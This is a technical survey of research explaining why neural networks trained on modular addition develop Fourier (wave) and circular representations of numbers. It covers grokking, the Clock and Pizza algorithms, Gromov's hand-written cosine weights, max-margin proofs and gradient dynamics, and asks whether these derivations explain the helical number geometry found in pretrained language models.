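# Fourier and helical number representations: do derivations from modular arithmetic explain the geometry found in language models?

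## Modular addition, circles and helices: what is to be explained

A language model represents each number as a long list of coordinates. In many models, some of these coordinates rise and fall as the number grows, most visibly with periods of 2, 5 and 10, while another rises steadily. The coordinates for one period, combined with the steadily rising one, trace a helix. Much smaller networks trained only on modular addition (adding and taking a remainder) also develop periodic coordinates, and several mathematical derivations explain why. Those derivations may not explain the geometry in language models, because the two kinds of network differ in task, data and size, and the same shape can have more than one origin.

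### Terms

A token is a unit of text that a model processes. It can be a word or a piece of a word, and a whole number such as 417 is often a single token. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes this vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Every layer adds its output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream.

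A hidden neuron is one unit inside an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative values into zero) and passes the result on through its output weights. The logits are the model's final outputs, one score for each possible answer. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's vectors to test whether some property can be easily read from them. A one-hot input is a vector of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the number.

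### Modular addition as a contest between cosines

Modular addition is the task of mapping a pair (a, b) to the remainder of a + b after division by p. Researchers usually take a prime p, and the whole task is then a table of p × p entries. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, write it in a form that already contains waves. For any whole number k from 1 to p − 1,

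(a + b) mod p = the c among 0, 1, …, p − 1 that maximizes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns, which here means that p divides k(a + b − c). Since p is prime and does not divide k, it must divide a + b − c, and this holds for exactly one c in the range.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8 and the remainder 1. With k = 1, the candidate c = 1 gets cos(2π) = 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get about 0.62, and the rest get negative scores. Other values of k pick the same winner but rank the losers differently:

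| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

The last column shows why a network might use several waves at once. With a single wave, the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one is 1 − cos(2π/p) for every k. That gap is 0.38 for p = 7 but about 0.0015 for p = 113, where a small error in the computation would change the answer. Several waves added together all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

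To find out which waves a set of embeddings contains, researchers apply the discrete Fourier transform over the numbers 0 to N − 1. Write e(n) for the embedding of n. In the convention of Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, the transform is

F(k/N) = (1/√N) · Σₙ e(n) · exp(−2πi·kn/N), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine. The frequency k/N is the number of waves per step, and the period N/k is the number of steps before the wave repeats. With N = 1000, a wave of period 10 appears at k = 100 and a wave of period 2 at k = 500. The squared length of the vector F(k/N) is the power at that frequency, summed over all coordinates of the embedding. A Fourier feature is a direction, or a pair of directions, along which the network's representation of n varies as such a cosine or sine.

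### Circles in small networks

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an early example of the circle in *Grokking*, a study of how networks generalize. They trained two-layer transformers on some of the entries in operation tables and had them fill in the rest. The networks received each number as an abstract symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 4 comes after 3. Some networks still recovered the order. In a plot of the output-layer weights of a network trained on modular addition, a line connecting each number to the one reached by adding 8 showed a circular arrangement.

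*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) linked this structure to generalization. Its toy network adds the embeddings of two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it in training. For ordinary addition, embeddings spaced evenly along a line satisfy every equation of this kind, and the networks' embeddings moved towards such a line. For modular addition, they formed a circle. This makes the waves in language models a little odd, because the sums in everyday text do not wrap around.

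Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took one network apart completely. It was a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons, trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. Its embeddings held cosines and sines at six frequencies, of which the later layers used five: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Write w for 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers combined the waves of a and b according to the school identities

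cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

and the output weights turned these into cos(w(a + b − c)) for every candidate c, summed over the five frequencies. A sum of that form accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Ablations supported the reading. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss markedly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. This is the Clock algorithm: turn each number into an angle, add the angles, read off the result.

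Grokking, the setting of all three studies, is generalization that arrives long after a network has memorized its training examples. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, on division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen entries took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Nanda and colleagues found that the Clock circuit grew gradually during the apparent standstill, and that the late jump came when weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, removed the memorized solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports a related account in which a memorizing and a generalizing circuit compete under weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training and test loss vary with the size of the weights. They could produce grokking on images, language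 and molecules, and remove it from algorithmic tasks. The waves can form without this delay. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on the full table modulo 23, which left no unseen entries to generalize to, and all 512 hidden neurons still settled on a single frequency each.

The Clock soon had a rival. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers modulo 59, one with normal attention and one whose attention weights they held constant. Both usually placed the numbers on circles. The first used the Clock. The second took the midpoint between the points for a and b, which lies inside the circle:

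midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs whose sums have the same remainder have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. The Clock needs to multiply its inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. The midpoint's angle is half the one required, and |cos t| − |sin t| doubles it because it is close to cos 2t. The score for c is then about |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. If a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is too near the centre to identify its line. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle kept and 91.4% with three, because the circles fail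 on different pairs.

As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention between the two designs, trained networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Many runs fitted neither description, even though this is the task for which theorists derived the waves. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, 34.31% passed the team's strict test for circular embeddings, as did around a tenth or less of the networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more tangled curves.

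### Helices in pretrained models

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, and nobody sets it tables of remainders. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, nevertheless found strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of several such models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, noticed a linear trend as well and proposed a single formula for both, which they fitted to three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. In this generalized helix, the residual stream for a number a is

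helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₘ), sin(2πa/Tₘ))ᵀ,

where T₁ to Tₘ are the periods and the matrix C says in which direction of the residual stream, and how strongly, each term appears.

With one period, this is an ordinary helix, up to stretching. For T = 10, each turn covers ten numbers, so 3, 13 and 23 lie directly above one another, and the height gives the size of the number. Period 2 is a degenerate case, since sin(πa) is zero at every whole number and the circle shrinks to two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. With several periods, each circle has its own pair of directions, and all of them share the linear term. Kantamneni and Tegmark use periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

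The periods found in language models differ from those in the small networks. A network trained modulo a prime p has waves of period p/k, which is about 8.07 for p = 113 and k = 14. Because p is prime, the only whole-number period longer than 1 is p itself. The periods in language models instead fit the decimal system, where the last digit repeats every ten numbers and parity every two.

### Describing a geometry and deriving it

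A Fourier transform or a fitted helix describes where numbers lie in a trained model's representation space. If the fit is good, it may also identify directions worth intervening on. It does not explain why training produced this geometry. A derivation starts from assumptions that do not mention the geometry and proves that the geometry follows, ideally including the periods and amplitudes of the waves.

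Some derivations start from assumptions about the task. Morwani and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer and squared activations, every neuron has a single frequency when the margin is as large as possible for a fixed size of weights. The margin is the smallest lead, over the dataset, of the right answer over the best wrong one. The proof needs this condition as well as the task, because the same kind of network can fit the whole addition table at a smaller margin with weights that are far from pure waves. Other derivations follow the training dynamics. For example, He and colleagues describe how frequencies compete inside each neuron from random starting weights until one dominates.

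A derivation can also rest on assumptions about the dataset. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. From this they derive, without using arithmetic, that simple word embeddings arrange the months in a circle. Each derivation holds only under its own conditions, so applying one to a language model requires checking whether the model meets those conditions or, if it doesn't, whether the result still holds.

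### Features, algorithm, cause

The question of whether the work on modular addition explains language models has three parts: whether the same features appear in them, whether the same algorithm uses those features, and whether the same cause produced them.

Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, both start from circular embeddings and differ only in later layers. Waves can also be present without any algorithm. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in the spectrum of how often each number occurs in a training corpus. A peak in the spectrum of a model's embeddings is therefore weak evidence that the model calculates with it. Changing the waves inside a running model and observing its answers gives stronger evidence.

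Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that their three language models add by a form of the Clock. Even if they are right, the circles in these models may have a different cause from those in small networks. A small network has to develop its circles by training on addition, whereas a language model may learn them from the statistics of text and later use them to add. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained the architecture of GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on addition from random starting weights, and it did not develop the high-frequency waves. When they supplied number embeddings from a pretrained model, which already had the waves from training on text, the network reached perfect test accuracy.

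## Hand-written weights and maximum-margin weights

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that let a network with one hidden layer add modulo p without training. All of these weights are values of cosines. Morwani and colleagues later proved that weights of this kind have the largest possible margin for their size, which offers a reason why training might produce them rather than other weights that do the task equally well.

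### Gromov's construction

Gromov's hidden neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, so a neuron picks out one weight u(a) for the first number and one weight v(b) for the second. It adds them, squares the sum and multiplies the result by an output weight w(c) for each candidate answer c. Its contribution to the score of c is

(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c),

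and the final score is the sum of these contributions over all neurons. Write ω for 2πk/p, the angle by which a wave of frequency k advances at each step. Gromov gives the three sets of weights in a neuron the same frequency but separate phases, or starting angles:

u(a) = cos(ωa + α), v(b) = cos(ωb + β), w(c) = cos(ωc + γ).

The square produces u(a)², v(b)² and the cross term 2u(a)v(b), which is the only part that involves both numbers. By the usual rule for a product of cosines,

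2u(a)v(b) = cos(ω(a + b) + α + β) + cos(ω(a − b) + α − β).

The sum a + b now appears inside a cosine. Multiplying that cosine by w(c) splits it in two:

½cos(ω(a + b − c) + α + β − γ) + ½cos(ω(a + b + c) + α + β + γ).

If γ = α + β, the phases in the first of these waves cancel, leaving ½cos(ω(a + b − c)). This term peaks when c is the right answer and is the same in every neuron of that frequency.

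Each neuron also produces eight other waves, which depend on combinations such as 2a − c or a − b + c. One of them, cos(ωc + γ), has twice the amplitude of the useful wave. But all eight contain some combination of the phases α and β, which Gromov draws at random for every neuron. Over N neurons, the sum of the useful waves grows in proportion to N, while the others largely cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of N. With enough neurons at every frequency, the scores approach a peak at c = a + b and a constant value elsewhere. A wider network has more neurons at the same frequencies, with new phases, which improves the cancellation.

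The same construction solves any task of the form f(a) + g(b) modulo p, such as a² + b². One-hot inputs have no order, so replacing a with f(a) and b with g(b) inside the cosines is enough. Gromov found no such formula for modular multiplication, although trained networks learned that task too.

Gromov found in tests, but did not prove, that the cosine weights also work with ReLU at larger widths. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, with random phases that satisfy the same condition, a ReLU network gives the right answer with a probability that tends to 1 as its width grows. However, cosines may not be the best choice for ReLU. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) compared hand-built networks over 40 random seeds and several widths. Cosine input weights gave the highest accuracy with squaring, but square waves, which jump between two values, gave the highest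 accuracy with ReLU.

This algebra proves that a solution made of waves exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Gromov examined that separately by training the same kind of network on about half of the pairs. The trained weights were close to the construction, in that they were periodic and α + β − γ clustered around zero, but the algebra doesn't explain why training led there. The trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the hand-written ones, presumably because an optimizer can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones do.

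### A solution without waves

Those reasons would be uninteresting if every network that adds correctly had to use waves. Morwani and colleagues give a counterexample with two neurons for each of the p² pairs. In the first neuron for a pair, u is 1 at the pair's first number and v is 1 at its second, and both are 0 elsewhere. The second neuron is the same except that v is −1 instead of 1. The output weights are ¼ and −¼ at the right answer and 0 at all others. When both inputs match, the two neurons together contribute

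¼(1 + 1)² − ¼(1 − 1)² = 1,

and when only one input matches, they contribute ¼ − ¼ = 0.

This network is a lookup table. It classifies every pair correctly and could store random answers just as well. Its weights have no preferred frequency, because a vector with a single non-zero entry has equal power at every frequency. Explaining why waves appear requires identifying a flaw in this network that doesn't affect its accuracy.

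### Why the margin matters

Morwani and colleagues answer that the lookup table has a small margin for the size of its weights. Each neuron multiplies three weights together, so doubling all the weights multiplies every score by eight, and the right answer's lead over the best wrong one grows by the same factor. Comparing two networks' margins therefore makes sense only after scaling their weights to the same size. The margin after this scaling is called the normalized margin.

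Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Regularization Matters* that, for cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for classification) with a penalty on large weights, the normalized margin of the global minimum approaches γ*, the largest that the architecture allows, as the penalty goes to zero. On a pair that the network already gets right, the loss shrinks roughly exponentially as the margin grows, so without a penalty, larger weights would always lower it further. With a very weak penalty, the optimal weights are very large, and the total loss depends almost entirely on the pairs with the smallest margin, because their exponential terms are much larger than the rest. The loss is therefore lowest for the weights that make the smallest margin as large as possible relative to their size.

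The theorem requires a homogeneous network, meaning that multiplying all its weights by t multiplies its outputs by a fixed power of t. That power is three for the squared-activation network.

### A norm that separates the neurons

The proof by Morwani and colleagues depends on measuring the size of a network's weights by their L2,3 norm. Let rᵢ be the ordinary length of the vector that contains all the input and output weights of neuron i. The L2,3 norm is the cube root of the sum of the rᵢ³. The more familiar L2 norm, which standard weight decay penalizes, is the square root of the sum of the rᵢ².

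The exponent 3 matches how the neurons scale. If a neuron's length doubles, its contribution to the scores and its share of the norm budget both grow eightfold. Replacing one neuron with eight copies of half its length therefore changes neither the scores nor the total norm. This allows the proof to proceed neuron by neuron, first finding the best neurons of length 1 and then combining them in any proportions.

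This argument would fail under the L2 norm, where a network of fixed norm gets the highest average margin by putting all its weight into one neuron. A single neuron can't work as a classifier, because (u(a) + v(b))² is never negative, so the neuron ranks the candidates in the order of w(c) whatever a and b are. The L2,3 norm is thus used because it suits the method. As far as this argument shows, networks trained under the L2 norm could still learn waves.

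### The certificate

A margin is a minimum over p² pairs, which is awkward to maximize directly. Morwani and colleagues instead look for weights θ* and a probability distribution q* over the pairs that fit together in two ways. Among all weights of norm 1, θ* must have the largest average margin under q*. And q* must put its probability only on pairs where the margin of θ* is smallest. If both hold, then for any other weights θ of norm 1,

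smallest margin of θ ≤ average margin of θ under q* ≤ average margin of θ* under q* = smallest margin of θ*.

The pair (θ*, q*) therefore certifies that no other weights have a larger margin than θ*. If other weights θ attain the same margin, both inequalities become equalities, so θ must also have the largest average margin under q*. This means we can determine what every maximum-margin network consists of by finding the neurons that maximize this average.

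Because the addition table looks the same from every entry, the natural guess for q* is the uniform distribution over all pairs. But even the average margin isn't a sum over neurons, because the margin subtracts the highest wrong score, and which wrong answer scores highest depends on all the neurons together. Morwani and colleagues replace the highest wrong score with the average of all p − 1 wrong scores. The result, which they call the class-weighted margin, splits into a sum over neurons. It is never smaller than the true margin, and the two are equal when all the wrong answers have equal scores. A network that maximizes the class-weighted margin and also gives all wrong answers equal scores therefore maximizes the true margin.

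In the earlier example with p = 7, one frequency has a true margin of only 0.38. The scores of its six wrong answers average −1/6, so the class-weighted margin is 7/6, or about 1.17. With equal weight on all three frequencies, the wrong answers tie and the true margin is 3.5, or about 1.17 per frequency. Combining the frequencies doesn't change the average lead per frequency, but it raises the true margin per frequency to that average because no wrong answer scores above the others.

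### The move to Fourier space

The remaining step is to find the neurons of length 1 with the largest class-weighted margin, averaged over all pairs. Adding a constant to every w(c) changes no margin, so we can assume w averages to zero. The terms with u(a)² then disappear from the average because, for any fixed a, the sum a + b runs through every remainder exactly once as b does, and w averages to zero over them. The terms with v(b)² disappear in the same way, leaving only the cross term.

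Now write û(j) for the Fourier transform of u at frequency j, this time without the factor 1/√N from the earlier definition, and likewise for v and w. Averaging over all a and b eliminates every product of waves whose frequencies differ. The average class-weighted margin of the neuron becomes

2/((p − 1)p²) · Σⱼ û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j), for j = 1, …, p − 1.

A neuron thus gains margin only from frequencies that all three of its weight vectors share. Since the weights are real numbers, the terms for j and −j combine, and the expression equals

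4/((p − 1)p²) · Σⱼ |û(j)| · |v̂(j)| · |ŵ(j)| · cos(αⱼ + βⱼ − γⱼ), for j = 1, …, (p − 1)/2,

where αⱼ, βⱼ and γⱼ are the phases of the three vectors at frequency j. The norm depends on amplitudes alone, so the phases are free, and the best choice makes each cosine equal to 1. That gives γⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼ. Gromov had imposed this condition to make the construction work, and here it follows from maximizing the margin.

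The neuron's length limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. Within one frequency, the product of three amplitudes is largest when all three are equal. A frequency that receives a fraction s of the allowed sum then contributes in proportion to s^(3/2). Because the exponent exceeds 1, splitting the sum across frequencies lowers the total contribution. Two frequencies with half each achieve 2 × (½)^(3/2), or about 71%, of what one frequency achieves alone, and five with a fifth each achieve about 45%. The optimal neuron therefore uses a single frequency, and all frequencies are equally good.

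This step produces the pure waves. It depends on a product of three weights that must share a frequency, and on a table complete enough for all the mismatched products to average out. The inputs have no circular structure, so the periodicity comes entirely from the labels, in which the sums wrap around at p.

### The theorem

Since an optimal neuron can't solve the task alone, Morwani and colleagues assemble a network from eight of them at each frequency. The function cos(ω(a + b − c)) expands into four products such as cos(ωa)·cos(ωb)·cos(ωc), up to sign. Two neurons produce each product exactly, through the identity

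(x + y)²z − (x − y)²z = 4xyz.

In Gromov's network, unwanted terms cancel approximately over many random phases. This construction uses eight chosen sets of phases to cancel them exactly. With (p − 1)/2 frequencies, the network has 4(p − 1) neurons. Up to scaling, the right answer scores (p − 1)/2 and every wrong answer scores −½. The printed proof has 0 in place of −½, but the argument only requires all wrong answers to have the same score. Every pair has the same margin, so the uniform distribution is a valid q*, which completes the certificate.

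The resulting theorem applies to a prime p > 2, the full table of pairs and a width of at least 4(p − 1). The largest possible L2,3 margin is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

In any network that attains the maximum margin, every active neuron consists of three cosines with the same frequency and amplitude, and their phases satisfy γ = α + β. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies must also occur in at least one neuron. This is because all wrong answers tie on every input pair (a, b), so the scores form a spike at c = a + b, apart from a term that does not depend on c. A spike has equal power at every frequency, and each neuron can supply power only at its own frequency.

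Even with its weights rescaled as favourably as possible, the lookup table has an L2,3 margin of 2/(3√3 · p²). For p = 71 that is about 0.00008, compared with 0.00046 for the waves. The waves' margin is larger by a factor of roughly √(p/2), which grows with the modulus.

### Trained networks compared with the theorem

Morwani and colleagues tested the prediction with p = 71. They trained networks of 500 hidden neurons for 40,000 steps of gradient descent, doubling the learning rate ten times because the gradients shrink exponentially late in training. One network used squared activations and a penalty on the L2,3 norm, as in the theorem. Its normalized margin rose to the theoretical maximum, and by the end of training virtually all of every neuron's spectral power was in a single frequency.

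The theorem does not apply to the other network, which used ReLU and an ordinary L2 penalty. Its neurons were close to single frequencies, with fractions mostly around 0.9. The square waves described in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* may explain part of the shortfall from 1, because a square wave is a cosine plus weaker waves at odd multiples of its frequency. Both networks used all 35 frequencies, with nearly equal numbers of neurons at each.

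This is strong support for the theory in the case of the squared-activation network, since the theory predicted a specific margin and training reached it. The experiment is less informative about the lookup table, which needs 2p² neurons (10,082 for p = 71) and so would not have fitted into a hidden layer of 500. Other solutions without clean waves might have fitted, but the runs don't show how many there are or how close their margins come to the maximum.

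### Sums of more than two numbers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of r numbers modulo p. Their neurons raise the sum of r input weights to the power r, because this is what creates a product of all r weights. The matching norm is L2,r+1. The maximum margin becomes

γ* = 2 · r! / ((2r + 2)^((r+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((r−1)/2)),

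which reduces to the earlier formula for r = 2. Each neuron again has a single frequency, the output phase is the sum of all r input phases, and every frequency appears.

To add r numbers modulo p, the construction requires 2^(2r−2) · (p − 1) neurons. The cosine of a longer sum expands into more products, and each product takes more neurons to isolate. For p = 47, adding two numbers takes 184 neurons and adding four takes 2,944. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may not be the tightest possible, so a network may need fewer.

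Li and colleagues trained a network of exactly 2,944 neurons on sums of four numbers modulo 47, using half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. After training, each neuron had a single frequency, and the neurons were spread almost uniformly across the frequencies. Runs with three and five numbers gave similar results. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), which follows Gromov's approach instead, reports a comparable match between hand-written and trained weights for sums of four numbers modulo 11. Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on modular sums and found two-dimensional cosine patterns in the matrices that determine attention. The theorem does not cover transformers, so this finding is empirical.

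The extension is limited as an explanation because its activation function changes with the task, so that a neuron always multiplies exactly as many weights as there are numbers to add. Most networks use the same activation function whatever they learn, and would have to build longer products some other way.

### Other groups

Modular addition is a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs according to a few rules. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means performing one after the other. The order matters, so no circle can represent this operation. The counterpart of a frequency is an irreducible representation. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices, and it is irreducible if it doesn't break up into smaller representations. For addition modulo p, the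 matrices are rotations, with one family for each frequency. Morwani and colleagues prove that in a maximum-margin network for certain groups, each neuron's weights come from a single representation and every non-trivial representation appears. Networks they trained on the rearrangements of three, four and five objects followed this pattern. The proof requires the representations to be real and to satisfy a further condition, which holds for rearrangements of up to five objects. Where that condition fails, a maximum-margin network may use only some of the representations.

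### How far the argument reaches

The proof assumes that the network trains on every pair. If some pairs are missing, the terms with u(a)² and the products of mismatched waves no longer average out exactly, and the best weights could be less tidy. The theorem also doesn't address the original puzzle of grokking, which only arises with unseen pairs. Waves still appear with incomplete tables, in Gromov's runs and those of Li and colleagues on half of the inputs, and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them. The theorem's conclusion evidently holds for these cases too, but the proof does not yet cover them.

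The requirement that every frequency appear matches the evidence less well. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues relied on only five of the 56 frequencies available for p = 113. Its architecture and norm were different, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that the last part of the theorem describes an extreme that many networks never approach. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) offers a reason, which is that a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough for a comfortable margin when the modulus is n. For p = 113 and equally weighted frequencies, the margin per frequency would be only 0.0015 with one frequency and 1.01 with all 56, while the five that the transformer used would reach about 0.48, nearly half of the maximum.

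Whether a network adds those further frequencies seems to depend on how it is trained. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), two-layer networks trained on all pairs spread their neurons uniformly over the frequencies, as in the experiments with p = 71. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured how accuracy modulo 31 changes when only some input frequencies are kept, and found that changing the learning rule made networks depend on more frequencies. The maximum margin is the same under either rule, so it can't explain the difference.

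The theorem is also about global optima. Wei and colleagues show where the best weights lie as the penalty vanishes, but training may never reach them. Morwani and colleagues review earlier proofs of a weaker guarantee for homogeneous networks trained without a penalty. Once the loss is low enough, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but that direction may not maximize it. Stronger guarantees exist for infinitely wide networks, including one by Wei and colleagues for gradient descent with added noise. However, they apply when outputs grow with the square of the weights, and the squared-activation network's outputs grow with the cube. The network with p = 71 did reach the maximum in experiments, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it would.

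The proof also compares only finished networks, so it doesn't explain how a neuron that starts with random weights loses all its frequencies but one, or how long that takes. And some networks develop waves that the margin argument doesn't explain. Gromov trained networks with plain gradient descent on the mean squared error, with no penalty on the weights. That loss sets a fixed target for every score and rises when a score overshoots it, so it doesn't reward an ever larger margin as cross-entropy does. The networks still developed periodic weights, with phases close to γ = α + β.

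## How gradient training arrives at one frequency per neuron

Early in training, the waves inside a neuron grow almost independently of one another, and larger waves grow faster. A wave that starts slightly larger than the others therefore comes to dominate, and the neuron ends up with a single frequency. He et al. derive this from the equations of gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Their analysis covers early training, which the margin theorem leaves out.

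### How the neurons combine

The experiments use the network described earlier, with 512 ReLU neurons trained on the full table modulo 23 with cross-entropy loss. Unlike Gromov's network, it applies the same input weights to both numbers, so u = v. After training, the weights of each neuron have the form

u(a) = A · cos(ωa + α), w(c) = B · cos(ωc + γ), with γ = 2α.

The output phase is double the input phase, which is Gromov's condition γ = α + β when both numbers have the same phase.

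He and colleagues replace ReLU with squaring in their theory. To check this substitution, they changed the activation in the trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power, but fell to about 4% with x or x³, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|, and when the phases are spread evenly, the ½x parts cancel across the network, so the output depends on the ½|x| parts.

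With squaring, a neuron's contribution to the score of candidate c is proportional to

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2α) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4α)].

Only the first term in the brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two depend on the phase α. They cancel across neurons, as in Gromov's construction, because the trained network's phases are spread evenly around the circle at each frequency. He et al. call this a majority vote among the neurons.

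The factor in front of the brackets does not cancel. As in the Pizza algorithm, it weakens a neuron's contribution when a and b lie on opposite sides of its circle. Multiplying it out gives

½cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼cos(ω(2b − c)),

so the network also gives some support to 2a and 2b. With all 11 frequencies equally represented, the scores for a = 3 and b = 5 are proportional to 10.5 at the right answer 8, 4.75 at the wrong answers 6 and 10, and −1 everywhere else. The right answer still wins, and larger weights widen its lead. In Gromov's network the two numbers have separate random phases, which makes the two false peaks cancel as well.

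### The growth of a single wave

An untrained neuron contains waves of every frequency, each with its own A, B, α and γ. Training has to bring the misalignment D = 2α − γ to zero.

When all the weights are tiny, the scores are too, and the network gives each of the p answers a probability close to 1/p. He and colleagues show that minimizing the cross-entropy loss then amounts to maximizing the average lead of the right answer over the mean of all scores. Apart from a constant factor, this is the class-weighted margin that Morwani and colleagues used in their proof. For a neuron with u = v, it is proportional to the sum of A² · B · cos D over all frequencies. Each frequency has its own term in the sum, so each one evolves as if the others were absent:

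dA/dt = 2p · A · B · cos D
dB/dt = p · A² · cos D
dD/dt = −p · (4B + A²/B) · sin D

Under the third equation, the misalignment D moves towards zero from either side. The first two equations make the amplitudes grow when D is below 90° and shrink when it is above, so a wave that starts above 90° shrinks before it grows. The equations also keep the product A² · B · sin D constant, so a wave becomes better aligned as it grows. If A and B start out equal, sin D has fallen to a fourteenth of its initial value by the time B has doubled. The phases therefore align while the weights are still small.

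Once a wave is aligned, A approaches √2 · B and the second equation becomes dB/dt = 2pB². Its solution from a starting value B₀ is

B(t) = B₀ / (1 − 2pB₀t).

This is faster than exponential growth, because B becomes infinite at the finite time 1/(2pB₀). If one aligned wave starts 10% larger than another, the smaller one has grown only elevenfold when the larger one diverges. In a real network the scores stop being small before anything diverges, and the equations no longer apply. But if the initial weights are small enough, one wave is already much larger than the others by then.

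He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. Each frequency's ticket is its amplitudes and misalignment in a neuron's initial weights. They tracked every frequency within one neuron, and the one that came to dominate had started with a comparatively large amplitude and a small misalignment. They found the same pattern when they systematically varied the two starting values.

### What the proofs cover

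The proofs cover less than this description. To show that phases align, He and colleagues assume that each neuron starts with one randomly chosen frequency, and they prove that the other frequencies remain negligible during the initial stage. This proof therefore does not cover competition between frequencies. A separate result allows several frequencies in each neuron but requires them all to start with the same amplitude. The frequency with the smallest misalignment then dominates, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. The advantage of a larger starting amplitude has been observed in experiments but not proved, though the growth equations make it easy to understand.

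The phase result also explains why the vote works. The random initial weights spread the phases evenly, and in the limit of infinitely many neurons, training keeps them evenly spread, with each output phase at twice the input phase.

A squared activation makes the mathematics easier but training harder. He et al. report that a few neurons with well-aligned initial phases can outgrow the rest and dominate the output, leaving too few others to cancel their errors. ReLU networks train more reliably, but their waves are less pure. Neurons that started with a single frequency developed weak waves at three and five times that frequency in the input weights, and at two and three times in the output weights. In the corresponding theorem, the effect of a gradient step on the r-th multiple shrinks as 1/r², so the original frequency remains dominant.

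Earlier work studied the dynamics of very wide networks, where a continuous distribution can replace individual neurons. According to He and colleagues, *Composing Global Optimizers to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) analysed a modified squared loss in Fourier space and heuristically derived how the frequencies evolve. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (Wang and Wang, 2025) made that derivation rigorous under an added symmetry constraint. Neither paper describes how frequencies compete inside a single neuron of a finite network.

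### Deriving the waves from the training data

The growth equations separate because He and colleagues write the weights as sums of waves, a choice that earlier studies of trained networks had suggested. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, from October 2026, objects that this assumes the form of the answer. It starts instead from statistics of the training examples and derives the waves from them.

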